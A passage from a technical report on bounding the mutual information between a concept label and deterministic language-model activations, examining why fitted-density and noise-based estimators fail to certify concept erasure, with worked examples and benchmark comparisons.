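P(z|c)/P(z) = P(x|c)/P(x)

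The right-hand side contains neither the network nor the eraser. Computing it would give I(C;X), the ceiling from the start of the report, which measures how much the text reveals about the label.

*Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* uses the term "implicit likelihood" for a conditional distribution that one can sample but not evaluate. The hidden variable that makes the density hard to evaluate is the participant's individual traits in the paper's psychology example, and everything in the text apart from the label when conditioning on a concept label.

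Some networks are designed to avoid this problem. A normalising flow, for example, is easy to invert, so the density of its output can be computed from a known density of its input. A language model is not designed to be easy to invert, and the distribution of its inputs is unknown.

### The marginal is not what is missing

The techniques of the last three sections mostly deal with the denominator, p(z), which they approximate with a variational marginal, a batch average, a blend of the two, or annealed importance sampling. These approximations matter when U has a vast number of possible values, because the true marginal averages over all of them.

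A concept label has only a few values, so the marginal is a short sum:

p(z) = Σ p(c) p(z|c)

For gender in Bias in Bios, this sum has two terms, and the label frequencies are easy to count. If we knew p(z|c) for both labels, we could therefore estimate I(C;Z) directly and would not need an upper bound.

Very large batches would also be unnecessary. The batch size needed for a good approximation grows like e^I, but the information I about a balanced binary label is at most ln 2, so e^I is at most 2.

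In the image generators that Brekelmans and colleagues studied, by contrast, the designer knows p(z|u), so the numerator is easy to estimate and only the marginal is difficult. For a concept label, their annealing method would be unnecessary for the marginal and could not supply the missing numerator.

Knowing the marginal exactly would not help either. To see why, assume for now that Z has a density, and write the mutual information as a difference of entropies:

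I(C;Z) = h(Z) − h(Z|C)

Here h(Z) = E[−log p(z)] is the differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables, and h(Z|C) is the differential entropy of Z within each label, averaged over labels. An upper bound on I(C;Z) needs an upper bound on h(Z) and a lower bound on h(Z|C).

With samples and a guessed density q, we can estimate E[−log q(z)], which is never below h(Z). This gives the upper bound we need for the first term. Applying the same method within each label also gives an upper bound on h(Z|C), but there we need a lower bound. We can't get one from a guessed density because the activations may have finer structure that q misses, which would make their entropy lower.

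Such structure could hide information about the label. In an invented example, the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into a million equal strips. Activations with label 0 are uniform over the odd-numbered strips, and those with label 1 are uniform over the even-numbered ones. The activation then determines the label, so the mutual information is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

If we draw 1,000 activations, the probability that at least two share a strip is only about 39%. A smooth density fitted to each label would be almost uniform, so the estimated information would be close to zero. A smooth classifier would do no better than chance. Someone who knew the pattern could read every label, but anyone else would need far more data or a lucky guess about the pattern.

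Real activations need not have such a regular pattern, but deterministic networks can produce fine structure in them. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) attributes the constant or infinite values of I(X;Z) to this structure, since the activations can encode the input in arbitrarily small variations. Ruling out such structure requires an assumption about how smooth p(z|c) is, which samples alone cannot establish.

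### When the label-conditional distribution has no density

Strictly, p(z|c) may not be a density, although we have written it as one. Mishra and colleagues point out that the activations a model can reach from prompts form a countable set of points. Von Strauss notes that this set is finite if the context length is limited. Each point has a probability, and the points together occupy no volume.

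The strict definition of I(C;Z) still applies, with probabilities in both the numerator and the denominator. But a KL-to-marginal bound with a continuous q would be infinite, just as it is when we condition on the text. A q that assigns probabilities to the reachable activations would avoid this, but constructing one requires some knowledge of which activations are reachable.

Researchers usually treat the activations as draws from a smooth density instead. This is often a sensible model for a large set of points, but it is an assumption about the data, and a fitted density depends on it.

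Linear erasure would also remove the density even if Z had one. Suppose an eraser removes one direction from a 768-dimensional activation by projecting onto the remaining 767. The erased vectors lie in a subspace with zero volume in the full space, so their distribution has no density over all 768 dimensions, and its KL divergence to any distribution with such a density is infinite.

We can solve this problem by describing each erased vector by 767 coordinates within the subspace and using densities over those. The change of coordinates is invertible on the subspace, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged.

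Staying in the full space and giving the removed direction a small artificial variance to avoid dividing by zero can produce large errors. If the variance is 10⁻⁶ in the numerator and 10⁻⁴ in the denominator, the log-ratio for every vector rises by ½ ln 100 = 2.3 nats, regardless of the label. This is more than three times the entropy of a balanced binary label.

Other common architectures have similar problems. Amjad and Geiger observe that, if the activation function meets the conditions of their theorem, a layer with more neurons than an earlier layer cannot have a continuous distribution over its full space. The output of a ReLU neuron usually has a mixed distribution, with a positive probability of being exactly zero and a density over positive values, so a valid calculation has to treat the zeros separately.

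Projection and discreteness together have a more serious consequence. Removing a direction merges two activations only if the difference between them points exactly along that direction. With a finite set of activations, this happens only by coincidence. If the original activations are distinct, the projected ones almost certainly are too, and then:

I(C;g(Z)) = I(C;Z) = I(C;X)

When each text deterministically produces one vector, a linear eraser of this kind removes no information about the label. It makes the label harder to extract, and may stop every linear classifier from finding it, but a reader with unlimited computation could still match each vector to its text. For the mutual information to be zero, the eraser would have to map texts with different labels to the same vectors, with the same proportion of each label at every vector. The goal of I(C;Z) = 0 therefore makes more sense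 in a model where activations have smooth, overlapping densities than in a strict description of texts and vectors.

### Treating the dataset as the population

One way to avoid the unknown distribution of texts is to treat the dataset as the whole population. Each of its N texts then has probability 1/N, which makes all the probabilities easy to compute, but the result is useless even though it is exact.

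If the N activations are distinct, each one identifies its text and therefore its recorded label, so H(C|Z) = 0 and I(C;Z) = H(C). For gender in Bias in Bios, I(C;Z) is 0.690 nats, and neither an erasure that keeps the vectors distinct nor shrinking every vector by a factor of a million would change it.

In the wider population, the corresponding value is I(C;X), which equals H(C) only if the text determines the label. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, note that this is true of many classification problems. It is nearly true of gender in a biography with pronouns. In the dataset, the value is H(C) even for labels assigned by coin flip, because each distinct text has only one recorded label.

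Amjad and Geiger show that, on a finite dataset, the mutual information changes only when different points merge or merged points separate. If two activations with different labels merge in a dataset of 400,000, one bit of uncertainty remains about each text's label. This lowers the mutual information by (2/400,000) ln 2, or about 0.0000035 nats. An eraser would have to merge a large share of the dataset to change the mutual information noticeably.

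Rounding the activations into bins, as in the earlier studies of I(X;Z), merges some of them. But the binned activation is a function of Z, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot carry more information about the label than Z does. Binning therefore gives a lower bound on that information, even with unlimited data.

With limited data, the binned estimate depends mostly on bin size. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* illustrates that when the bins are so wide that most points share one, the estimated information about both the input and the label is close to zero. But dividing each of 768 coordinates into just two bins creates about 10²³¹ cells, and if nearly every activation then has its own cell, the estimate returns to H(C).

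### Turning the ratio round

The other form of the mutual information avoids densities of Z altogether:

I(C;Z) = E[log p(c|z)/p(c)]

The denominator p(c) is the frequency of each label, and the numerator p(c|z) is the probability of a label given an activation. Both are ordinary probabilities, so it no longer matters whether Z has a density, lies in a subspace or takes only discrete values. A classifier can also learn p(c|z) without modelling how the 768 coordinates vary together.

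But the numerator still contains the unknown quantity. Replacing it with a trained classifier q(c|z) gives the Barber–Agakov lower bound again, as with any probe. In the example with a million strips, a classifier that always outputs 50:50 would give a bound of zero, while the true information is 0.693 nats.

Exchanging the roles of C and Z in the KL-to-marginal bound does not help either. This gives:

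I(C;Z) ≤ E[KL(p(c|z)||q(c))]

The inequality is correct, and setting q(c) to the true label frequencies makes it exact. However, it requires knowing the true p(c|z), which by Bayes' rule is equivalent to knowing the ratio p(z|c)/p(z).

The table below lists the possible combinations, assuming that Z has a density wherever a density appears and that the averages are over the true population. A q marks a guess. With deterministic activations, only the combinations with a guess in the numerator are available for I(C;Z).

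| Log-ratio to average | What must be known | What is guessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(z\|x) / q(z), random encoder | p(z\|x) | p(z) | Upper bound on I(X;Z), and so on I(C;Z) |
| p(z\|x) / q(z), deterministic encoder | No density p(z\|x) exists | p(z) | Infinite for any continuous q |
| p(z\|c) / Σ p(c)p(z\|c) | p(z\|c) and p(c) | Nothing | Exact I(C;Z) |
| p(z\|c) / q(z) | p(z\|c) | p(z) | Upper bound on I(C;Z) |
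| q(z\|c) / p(z) | p(z) | p(z\|c) | Lower bound on I(C;Z) |
| q(z\|c) / q(z) | Neither density | p(z\|c) and p(z) | Neither an upper nor a lower bound |
| p(c\|z) / q(c) | p(c\|z) | p(c) | Upper bound on I(C;Z) |
| q(c\|z) / p(c) | p(c) | p(c\|z) | Lower bound on I(C;Z) |

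## What does the number mean when a fitted density replaces the missing one?

Nobody can evaluate p(z|c) for deterministic activations, but a researcher with labelled activations can fit a model to the activations of each label and use the model instead. We call this fitted conditional density q(z|c), and write r(z) for whatever stands in for the marginal. The estimate is then:

J = E[log q(z|c)/r(z)]

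Computing J requires only an average over labelled activations. But J can lie above or below I(C;Z), and the most natural choice of r makes it a lower bound.

### Two errors with opposite signs

To compare J with the true mutual information, insert the true densities into the log-ratio:

log q(z|c)/r(z) = log p(z|c)/p(z) + log p(z)/r(z) − log p(z|c)/q(z|c)

Averaging each term over labels and activations gives:

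J = I(C;Z) + KL(p(z)||r(z)) − E[KL(p(z|c)||q(z|c))]

*Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* derives the same identity for experiments whose likelihood one can sample from but not evaluate. A poor fit to the marginal raises the estimate, and a poor fit to the conditional density lowers it. When the conditional density is known, only the upward error remains, so the KL-to-marginal formula is an upper bound.

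The running Gaussian example has a true value of 0.693 nats. Suppose a researcher fits N(u,2) to a conditional density that is really N(u,1). This lowers the estimate by 0.097 nats, and the final value depends on the marginal:

| Marginal r | Upward error (nats) | Estimate J (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| N(0,4), the true marginal | 0 | 0.597 |
| N(0,5) | 0.012 | 0.608 |
| N(0,8) | 0.097 | 0.693 |
| N(0,16) | 0.318 | 0.915 |

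The true marginal gives the lowest estimate, which is too low. N(0,8) gives exactly the right answer, but only because two errors cancel. A researcher who improved the marginal from N(0,16) to N(0,5) would turn an overestimate into an underestimate and could not detect the change from the calculation.

The same paper uses the triangle inequality to show that the error, |J − I|, is at most the sum of the two KL terms. That sum equals −E[log r(z) + log q(z|c)] plus a constant that does not depend on either model. Fitting both models by maximum likelihood therefore lowers the bound on the error, which justifies the usual training procedure. But the bound cannot be computed, because the constant contains the entropy of Z and the entropy of Z within each label, both of which are unknown.

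### When does the fitted formula remain an upper bound?

*CLUB* gives conditions under which the fitted formulas are still upper bounds. The fitted KL-to-marginal formula is an upper bound if:

E[KL(p(z|u)||q(z|u))] ≤ KL(p(z)||r(z))

For the fitted leave-one-out formula, r(z) becomes the average of q(z|uⱼ) over the other K − 1 samples, and the right-hand side becomes an expectation over those samples.

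The paper concludes that a good enough approximation preserves the upper bound, but this is true only if q approximates the conditional at least as well as r approximates the marginal. This condition gets easier to meet as q improves and harder as r improves, and if r is exact, q must be exact too.

Samples cannot verify the condition. Each KL divergence is a cross-entropy minus an entropy. The cross-entropies E[−log q(z|c)] and E[−log r(z)] are easy to estimate from fresh data. Moving them to one side and the entropies to the other turns the condition into:

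h(Z) − h(Z|C) ≤ E[log q(z|c)/r(z)]

The left side is I(C;Z) and the right side is J, so the condition restates the claim that J is an upper bound. Checking it requires knowing I(C;Z), the quantity the researcher set out to bound.

*CLUB* also analyses its own contrastive formula. With a fitted density, this is an upper bound exactly when the fitted joint distribution is at least as close to the true joint distribution as to the product of the marginals, measured by KL divergence from each true distribution to the fitted one. If this fails but the fit error E[KL(p(z|u)||q(z|u))] is at most ε, the estimate is within ε of the truth. In both cases:

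I(U;Z) ≤ estimate + ε

The same inequality holds for the fitted KL-to-marginal and leave-one-out formulas by the error identity, so a proven limit on the fit error would restore the guarantee. The paper argues that a neural network can make ε small with enough samples, but its analysis assumes that the true conditional and the model are both Gaussian with an identity covariance matrix, which leaves only the mean to learn. Nobody knows this much about the distribution of activations given a concept label.

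Even if the model family is correct, ε might not be small enough. Suppose BERT's activations on Bias in Bios were exactly Gaussian given the gender label, with a separate mean and covariance matrix for each label. With the parameter and biography counts given earlier, the usual large-sample approximation gives an average fit error of about 296,064/400,000 = 0.74 nats, which exceeds the label's entropy. Reducing the error to 0.02 nats would take about 15 million biographies.

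Without that assumption, the fit error has no known upper bound. Fresh data can show that a model is bad, because a better one will assign the data a higher likelihood. But if no other model tried so far does better, an untried one still may.

### For a label, the natural marginal gives a lower bound

A concept label has few values, so the obvious marginal is the mixture of the fitted densities:

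r(z) = Σ p(c) q(z|c)

This choice guarantees that J is no higher than the true mutual information. To see why, apply Bayes' rule to the fitted densities, which turns them into a classifier:

q(c|z) = p(c) q(z|c)/r(z)

Rearranging gives q(z|c)/r(z) = q(c|z)/p(c), so:

J = E[log q(c|z)/p(c)] = I(C;Z) − E[KL(p(c|z)||q(c|z))]

This is the Barber–Agakov lower bound, computed with a classifier built from two density models instead of a probe. Like a probe, it can show that information remains, but no value can prove that the information has been erased.

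*Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* proves this differently. It inserts log q(z|c)/r(z) into the Donsker–Varadhan lower bound, whose correction term is the logarithm of an average over independent pairs. For each z, averaging q(z|c)/r(z) over the labels gives 1, so the correction is zero and the bound equals J. The paper notes that this is possible when the unknown quantity has finitely many values, as a concept label does.

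Fitting r separately does not remove the problem. Let m(z) be the mixture of the fitted densities. The estimate then exceeds the lower bound by:

KL(p(z)||r(z)) − KL(p(z)||m(z))

A separate marginal raises the estimate only if it fits the activations worse than the mixture does. Any protection against underestimating the information therefore comes from this worse fit, and nobody knows how much worse it has to be.

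The fitted leave-one-out formula has a similar weakness. As the batch grows, the average over the other samples approaches the mixture, so the estimate approaches the same lower bound. For a balanced binary label and a batch of 64, the estimate exceeds that bound by at most about 0.008 nats, by a first-order calculation that requires the fitted densities to overlap. For a label, then, fitting the density turns the formula from an upper bound into almost exactly a lower bound.

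The form of the density model determines which probe it resembles. Gaussians give a linear classifier if they share a covariance matrix and a quadratic one if they don't. With unlimited data, a linear probe trained directly on the labels would give a bound at least as high as the shared-covariance Gaussians would. If a linear eraser has made the class means equal, the two shared-covariance Gaussians are identical and the estimate is zero, however much information remains in other features of the activations.

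As with any Barber–Agakov bound, the researcher must evaluate J on fresh samples. A kernel density estimate places a small bump of probability on every training activation, and evaluating it on those same activations has the same flaw as binning. The resulting estimate is close to H(C) when the bumps are very narrow and close to zero when they are very wide.

### Two labels with the same mean and variance

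A one-dimensional example shows how badly a fitted density can fail. The two labels are equally common:

- For label 0, the activation is −1 or 1 with equal probability.
- For label 1, it is 0 with probability ½, and −√2 or √2 with probability ¼ each.

Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 ensures that the densities exist. The five clusters remain far apart, so the activation determines the label almost perfectly, and the mutual information is ln 2 = 0.693 nats to three decimal places. A simple rule recovers the label by predicting 0 if the activation's distance from zero is between 0.7 and 1.2, and 1 otherwise.

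Both labels have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.0001. With unlimited data, the Gaussian fitted to label 0 is therefore identical to the one fitted to label 1. Their mixture is the same Gaussian again, so every log-ratio is zero and J = 0. The error identity accounts for the result:

| Term | Nats |
|---|---|
| True mutual information | 0.693 |
| Upward error from the marginal | +3.046 |
| Downward error from the fitted conditionals | −3.739 |
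| Estimate J | 0.000 |

The triangle inequality gives the sum of the two errors as an upper bound on the estimate's error. That sum is 6.785 nats, nearly ten times the estimate's actual error. Making the noise ten times smaller would add 2.303 nats to each of the two errors and leave the estimate at zero.

Fitted leave-one-out and fitted CLUB are also zero, since they compare identical densities. The fitted KL-to-marginal formula can be positive if r is wrong. With r = N(0,10) it gives 0.701 nats, which happens to exceed the true mutual information. But this number measures only the mismatch between two Gaussians. It would be the same if someone reassigned the labels by coin flip, because the mean and variance for each label would not change.

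A more flexible model, such as a mixture of a few narrow Gaussians for each label, would solve this example. It would fit far better on fresh data, and J would rise towards 0.693 nats from below. A histogram would reveal the clusters in one dimension, but in 768 dimensions a researcher might not know which directions to examine, and every model they try could fail to capture a finer pattern, like the million strips described earlier.

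An eraser trained to minimise J can lower it by removing information or by rearranging the activations into a shape that the fitted density describes poorly. *CLUB* reduces the risk of such rearrangement by updating the fitted density before each update of the encoder, but refitting helps only to the extent that the model family can describe the new shape. An eraser trained against Gaussian models could reach J = 0 by producing activations like those in the example, while the label stays fully readable.

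### Where two fitted densities worked well

Fitted densities can still give accurate estimates. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* tested an estimator with two separately fitted densities on two problems without a usable likelihood. The mixed-effects problem, inspired by psychological testing, is to estimate how much a response reveals about effects common to the whole population when individual differences also affect the response. The extrapolation problem is to find which labelled data would best help predict labels in a different region.

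The next table gives the root-mean-square bias, then the square root of the mean variance, both in nats. LFIRE is an earlier method that estimates the density ratio by logistic regression.

| Method | Mixed effects | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Two fitted densities | 0.055, 0.008 | 0.003, 0.004 |
| Barber–Agakov lower bound | 0.048, 0.054 | 0.011, 0.007 |
| Donsker–Varadhan lower bound | 0.095, 0.024 | 0.003, 0.006 |
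| LFIRE | 0.375, 0.258 | Not applicable |

The two-density estimator had the lowest mean squared error on both problems, although it is not a bound. In the original units, its squared bias was 0.00306 and its variance 0.0000594 on mixed effects, while on extrapolation its squared bias was 0.0000069 and its variance 0.0000184. The results come from five runs, averaged over many possible experimental designs.

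The researchers then used the estimator in a live experiment on how people respond to features of stylised faces. After each answer, the system updated its model and chose the next stimulus from 36 options. Over ten trials, this left less uncertainty about the population-wide effects than choosing stimuli at random.

Choosing an experiment requires only that the estimates rank the options correctly, so a small error in either direction does little harm. A small underestimate matters more when certifying an erasure. If the estimated mutual information with a balanced binary label were zero but the true value were 0.055 nats, Fano's inequality would allow a classifier to reach about 66% accuracy.

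The paper recommends choosing an estimator that models whichever variable has fewer dimensions, which also counts against using this one for concept labels. For a concept label and a 768-dimensional activation, the recommended choice is to model the label given the activation, as a probe does.

### Why fitted CLUB was accurate in simulations

*CLUB* tested fitted versions of the upper bounds on the 20-dimensional Gaussian problem of Poole and colleagues and on its cubed version. The fitted density was a Gaussian whose mean and variances came from neural networks with one hidden layer. At each level of mutual information, *CLUB* drew 4,000 batches of 64 samples. The table gives root-mean-square errors in nats.

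| True mutual information | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gaussian** | | | | | |
| Fitted leave-one-out | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 2.16 | 4.13 |
| Fitted CLUB | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 2.13 | 4.07 |
| Fitted KL-to-marginal | 1.96 | 3.92 | 5.86 | 7.83 | 9.78 |
| InfoNCE | 0.77 | 1.69 | 2.93 | 4.43 | 6.15 |
| **Cubed** | | | | | |
| Fitted leave-one-out | 1.52 | 2.36 | 2.99 | 2.88 | 2.68 |
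| Fitted CLUB | 1.49 | 2.43 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.63 |
| Fitted KL-to-marginal | 1.45 | 3.22 | 5.06 | 6.92 | 8.81 |
| InfoNCE | 0.67 | 1.37 | 2.59 | 4.18 | 5.99 |

On the Gaussian problem, fitted leave-one-out and fitted CLUB stayed close to the true mutual information up to about 6 nats and were more accurate than InfoNCE throughout. The fitted KL-to-marginal formula was barely more accurate than an estimator that always returned zero.

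With the exact conditional density, the CLUB formula would give 4.43 nats when the true mutual information is 2 nats, and 34.4 nats when it is 10. The reported errors with a fitted density are only 0.39 and 4.07 nats, so the fit's own error must have cancelled much of the formula's overestimate. An exact fit was impossible because a single hidden layer of 15 units cannot reproduce a linear relationship that varies in 20 independent directions. A larger network might have brought the estimates closer to the true CLUB bound and so further from the true mutual information.

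On the cubed problem, a Gaussian describes the conditional density poorly. At 2 nats, the error of fitted leave-one-out rose from 0.36 to 1.52 nats, more than twice that of InfoNCE. At low information, the range that matters for erasure, the accuracy of the fitted formulas depended heavily on whether the model family matched the data.

### Removing domain information from images

*CLUB* also used the fitted formulas for domain adaptation, a task that resembles concept erasure. A classifier learns from labelled images of one kind and must then classify unlabelled images of another kind. The researchers trained one encoder to describe an image's content and another to describe which collection it came from, while minimising the estimated mutual information between their outputs. No conditional density was known, so every upper bound needed a fitted one.

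One test measured transfer from MNIST digits to MNIST-M, which places the digits on colourful backgrounds. Accuracy on the new images was 76.2% with fitted leave-one-out and 76.4% with the fitted KL-to-marginal formula. Penalties built from three lower bounds gave between 83.3% and 88.4%, and CLUB with one unmatched pair per sample gave 94.6%. In transfer from photographs of house numbers to MNIST, fitted leave-one-out could not even reduce the training loss. The researchers attribute this to numerical instability, as they do its failure on MNIST with a known density.

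Fitted leave-one-out and fitted CLUB had almost identical errors in the Gaussian simulations, so accuracy on a simple test did not predict usefulness in training. Classification accuracy does not measure how much information the content vectors still carried about the image collection. CLUB worked well as a training penalty in these experiments, but that doesn't show that its final value was an upper bound.

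If C and Z are independent, matched and unmatched pairs have the same distribution, so the expected value of fitted CLUB is exactly zero for every q fixed in advance. A value clearly different from zero on fresh data is therefore evidence that information remains after an erasure. But a value of zero does not establish independence, as the example with equal means and variances shows.

### Replacing the density with a learned score

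A researcher can go further and replace the density with a critic, a score that need not be normalised. Fürst, Rumetshofer and colleagues (2021) did this with the leave-one-out formula in *CLOOB* to train a model that matches images with captions. To compute the score, they divide the similarity between the image and caption vectors by a temperature setting, then take the exponential.

They state plainly that the leave-one-out objective with neural networks is not an upper bound on mutual information. It would be one if the critic had the form

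e^f(u,z) = a(z) p(z|u)

for some positive function a. The factor a(z) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, which leaves the original leave-one-out bound. Training does not ensure that a critic has this form. A critic that gives every pair the same score makes the averaged formula zero, whatever the true mutual information.

Fürst and colleagues wanted to increase the agreement between images and captions, so they did not need an upper bound. They chose the leave-one-out form for its gradients. The InfoNCE gradient equals the leave-one-out gradient times one minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct match, so it shrinks when the model already matches a pair confidently. The leave-one-out objective lacks this factor, so the model continues to learn from the mismatched pairs. Their system, which also changes how the model retrieves embeddings, outperformed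 the earlier image-and-caption model CLIP at classifying images from datasets it had not trained on.

### Recent results on discrete and continuous data

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* compares several families of estimators and finds that none is best in every setting. It attributes much of the bias in simple density-based estimates to marginals that do not match the fitted joint density. In 2025, Ni and Lotz proposed a partial remedy that models all the densities with a single network, but according to the benchmark paper, such methods have no formal guarantee.

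If the marginals match, the error is at most the KL divergence from the true joint distribution to the fitted one. For a label whose frequencies are known, this divergence is the fit error E[KL(p(z|c)||q(z|c))]. Combined with the lower-bound result for mixtures, this means the estimate never exceeds the true mutual information and is below it by at most the fit error.

One test in the benchmark pairs a continuous variable with a discrete one by rounding normally distributed numbers to a fixed set of levels. Of the six distributions tested, this was the hardest for both nearest-neighbour estimators, which infer density from the distances between samples. The KSG estimator's average error was at least 2.23 nats on this test, compared with 1.09 to 1.95 nats on the others at its best setting. The WKL estimator's average error on this test was at least 4.84 nats. The benchmark's true values are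 spread evenly from 0 to 10 nats, so an estimator that always returned zero would have an average error of 5 nats.

Another test, which is closer to concept labels, used pairs of 16-dimensional embeddings of CIFAR-10 photographs. The two embeddings in a pair shared only information about the object's class. The true mutual information ranged from 0 to 2.3 nats. KSG was within 0.01 nats of the truth, and three critic-based estimators were within 0.03. MINDE-C, which uses a diffusion model, had errors of 0.07 to 0.23 nats. Its variant MINDE-J was wrong by 4.06 nats even when the two embeddings were independent.

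With 512-dimensional embeddings, the critic-based estimators stayed within 0.05 nats. Both diffusion estimators failed numerically, and the nearest-neighbour estimators exceeded the time limit. According to the researchers, a generative estimator must also learn features of each embedding that are unrelated to the shared information. Fitting a density to the activations for one label also requires learning such features.

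Estimates of mutual information can depend on how the data are distributed, even when the true value is the same. In a 64-dimensional test with 128 nats of mutual information, MINDE-C estimated about 100 nats for normally distributed variables, but only 50 after an invertible transformation made each coordinate uniform. Diffusion estimators also work with slightly noisy versions of the data, which, according to the paper, can lose a great deal of information when the relationship between the variables is very precise.

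The CIFAR-10 test assumes that a classifier can recover the class perfectly from each embedding, because otherwise the true mutual information would be unknown. The good results therefore show how well an estimator finds information that is easy to extract, but an eraser may leave information that is hard to extract.

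## What would have to change for such a bound to apply?

To bound I(C;Z) from above, researchers must be able to calculate a conditional density or probability. They can make this possible by adding noise to the activation, rounding it to a few possible values, assuming a form for the density, or studying generated texts whose probabilities they know. Each change gives a valid bound, but on a different variable, only under an assumption, or for a different population.

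### Adding noise to the activation

Suppose a system releases a noisy activation Z′ in place of the clean one:

Z′ = f(X) + Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate

Gaussian noise is added to the output of f, which includes the eraser if there is one. The input-conditional density p(z′|x) is then a Gaussian centred on f(x), which anyone who can run the network can evaluate. All the upper bounds on I(X;Z′) therefore apply, and each also bounds I(C;Z′).

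A bound on everything Z′ contains about the text is usually far too loose for one label. But the KL-to-marginal bound cannot be applied to the label directly, as Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, point out, because p(z′|c) is still an unknown average over texts. They rearrange the identity introduced earlier, which Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, had used for the same purpose:

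I(C;Z′) = I(X;Z′) − I(X;Z′|C)

The identity still holds because the added noise is independent of the label, so subtracting a lower bound on I(X;Z′|C) from an upper bound on I(X;Z′) gives an upper bound on I(C;Z′). Poole and colleagues combine an upper and a lower bound in the same way to limit the dependence between the coordinates of a representation.

The leave-one-out and inclusive averages provide the two bounds. Draw K labelled texts at random and add noise to each activation. Let Kᵢ be the number of texts that share text i's label, including text i itself. Define a class average and an overall average:

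aᵢ = (1/Kᵢ) Σ p(z′ᵢ|xⱼ), over all j with cⱼ = cᵢ

bᵢ = (1/(K−1)) Σ p(z′ᵢ|xⱼ), over all j ≠ i

The leave-one-out bound on I(X;Z′) averages log p(z′ᵢ|xᵢ)/bᵢ. The inclusive bound within each label averages log p(z′ᵢ|xᵢ)/aᵢ, and this is a lower bound on I(X;Z′|C). When we subtract one from the other, p(z′ᵢ|xᵢ) cancels:

I(C;Z′) ≤ E[(1/K) Σᵢ log aᵢ/bᵢ]

The class average must include the sample's own term and the overall average must exclude it, so that the first average is too high and the second is too low.

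### What happens when the noise is small

If different texts have different activations, this bound diverges as the noise shrinks. The sample's own density then dominates the class average, while the overall average depends on the nearest other activation. If that activation is at distance D, the log-ratio is roughly D²/(2σ²). With D = 1, this is about 50 nats at σ = 0.1 and 200 nats at σ = 0.05.

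Keeping each sample's own term in both averages prevents the divergence. When the noise is very small, that term dominates both averages, and the log-ratio becomes ln(K/Kᵢ). Its average over the batch is the entropy of the labels in the dataset, which is 0.690 nats for gender in Bias in Bios. Treating the dataset as the whole population gives the same uninformative answer.

However, this second formula is also an upper bound on average if the researcher samples each label separately and matches the true label frequencies. The formula gives the exact mutual information for a population whose true densities are the class averages. For fixed label frequencies, mutual information is a convex function of those densities. By Jensen's inequality, replacing them with random approximations that are correct on average cannot lower its expected value. Each class average is computed from a limited number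 of texts, which makes the labels look more different, on average, than they are.

This version never exceeds the entropy of the labels, so it is the better choice when the noise is small. If the labels are drawn at random instead, the expected value can fall below I(C;Z′), but for a binary label the gap is at most about 1/(2K) nats.

### A bound on the noisy activation does not cover the clean one

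Suppose two labels are equally common, and the clean activation is −1 for one and 1 for the other. The system adds Gaussian noise with variance 4. Each label has only one clean activation, so p(z′|c) is a known Gaussian and the KL-to-marginal bound applies directly. With q = N(0,4) the bound is 0.125 nats, and with q = N(0,5), which has the same variance as the true marginal, it is 0.112 nats. Both are well below the label's entropy of 0.693 nats.

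By Fano's inequality, 0.112 nats limits any classifier that sees only Z′ to an accuracy of about 73%. The best classifier, which guesses from the sign of Z′, is right 69% of the time. But the clean activation still determines the label, so I(C;Z) is 0.693 nats. The data-processing inequality gives I(C;Z′) ≤ I(C;Z), so an upper bound on I(C;Z′) does not bound I(C;Z) from above.

The next table repeats the calculation with less noise. Information is in nats.

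| Noise variance | Bound, q with the noise variance | Bound, q with the total variance | True I(C;Z′) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 69% |
| 0.44 | 1.125 | 0.589 | 0.527 | 93% |
| 0.11 | 4.5 | 1.151 | 0.689 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2.308 | 0.693 | 100% |

The lower rows also apply when the system releases the same activation several times with fresh noise. Averaging nine releases reduces the noise variance from 4 to 0.44, and averaging 36 reduces it to 0.11. A certificate for one noisy release therefore doesn't cover repeated queries unless the system stores the first noisy vector and returns it every time.

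The noise must also be part of the system, not just the measurement. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* contrasts earlier studies, which added noise or bins only to compute mutual information, with the networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, which had noise in every hidden layer during both training and use. For erasure, the bound describes what someone reading the activations can see only if the noise is in the activations themselves.

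Small amounts of noise can be harmless to performance. Goldfeld and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST with activations between −1 and 1. The network without noise made about 50 errors on the validation images, compared with 51 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 86 for 0.2 and about 2,200 for 0.5.

### High-dimensional activations

Real activations contain much more than the label, which makes the noisy bounds hard to use. For example, we can add 767 coordinates unrelated to the label to the example with noise variance 4. Each is Gaussian with variance 12 and receives the same noise. The true I(C;Z′) is still 0.111 nats, but each new coordinate adds 0.693 nats to I(X;Z′), which rises to about 532 nats.

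The identity should remove this excess, since I(X;Z′|C) rises by the same amount. But the inclusive bound cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of texts it averages. With 200,000 texts per label, that limit is 12.2 nats, so subtracting the bound from even a good upper bound on I(X;Z′) leaves about 520 nats. Keeping each text's own term in both averages gives about 0.693 nats. Neither result reflects that the noise has hidden most of the label, because every text in the dataset is still easy to tell apart from the others.

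We could add enough noise to make the bound on I(X;Z′) small without subtracting anything. With a Gaussian q, that bound is at most (d/2) ln(1 + s/σ²), where s is the average variance of the d clean coordinates and σ² is the noise variance. For 768 coordinates and a target of 0.1 nats, σ² would have to be about 3,800 times s. The released vector would then contain almost no information about the text, including the information the eraser was supposed to keep.

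More data helps, but slowly. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) proves that estimating the entropy of an unknown signal plus known Gaussian noise to a given accuracy takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension in the worst case, though more slowly when there is more noise. The paper's estimator places a Gaussian around each clean sample and computes the entropy of the resulting mixture, as our formula with both own terms does implicitly. The estimator's error falls at the best possible rate in the number of samples, but the constant still grows exponentially with the dimension.

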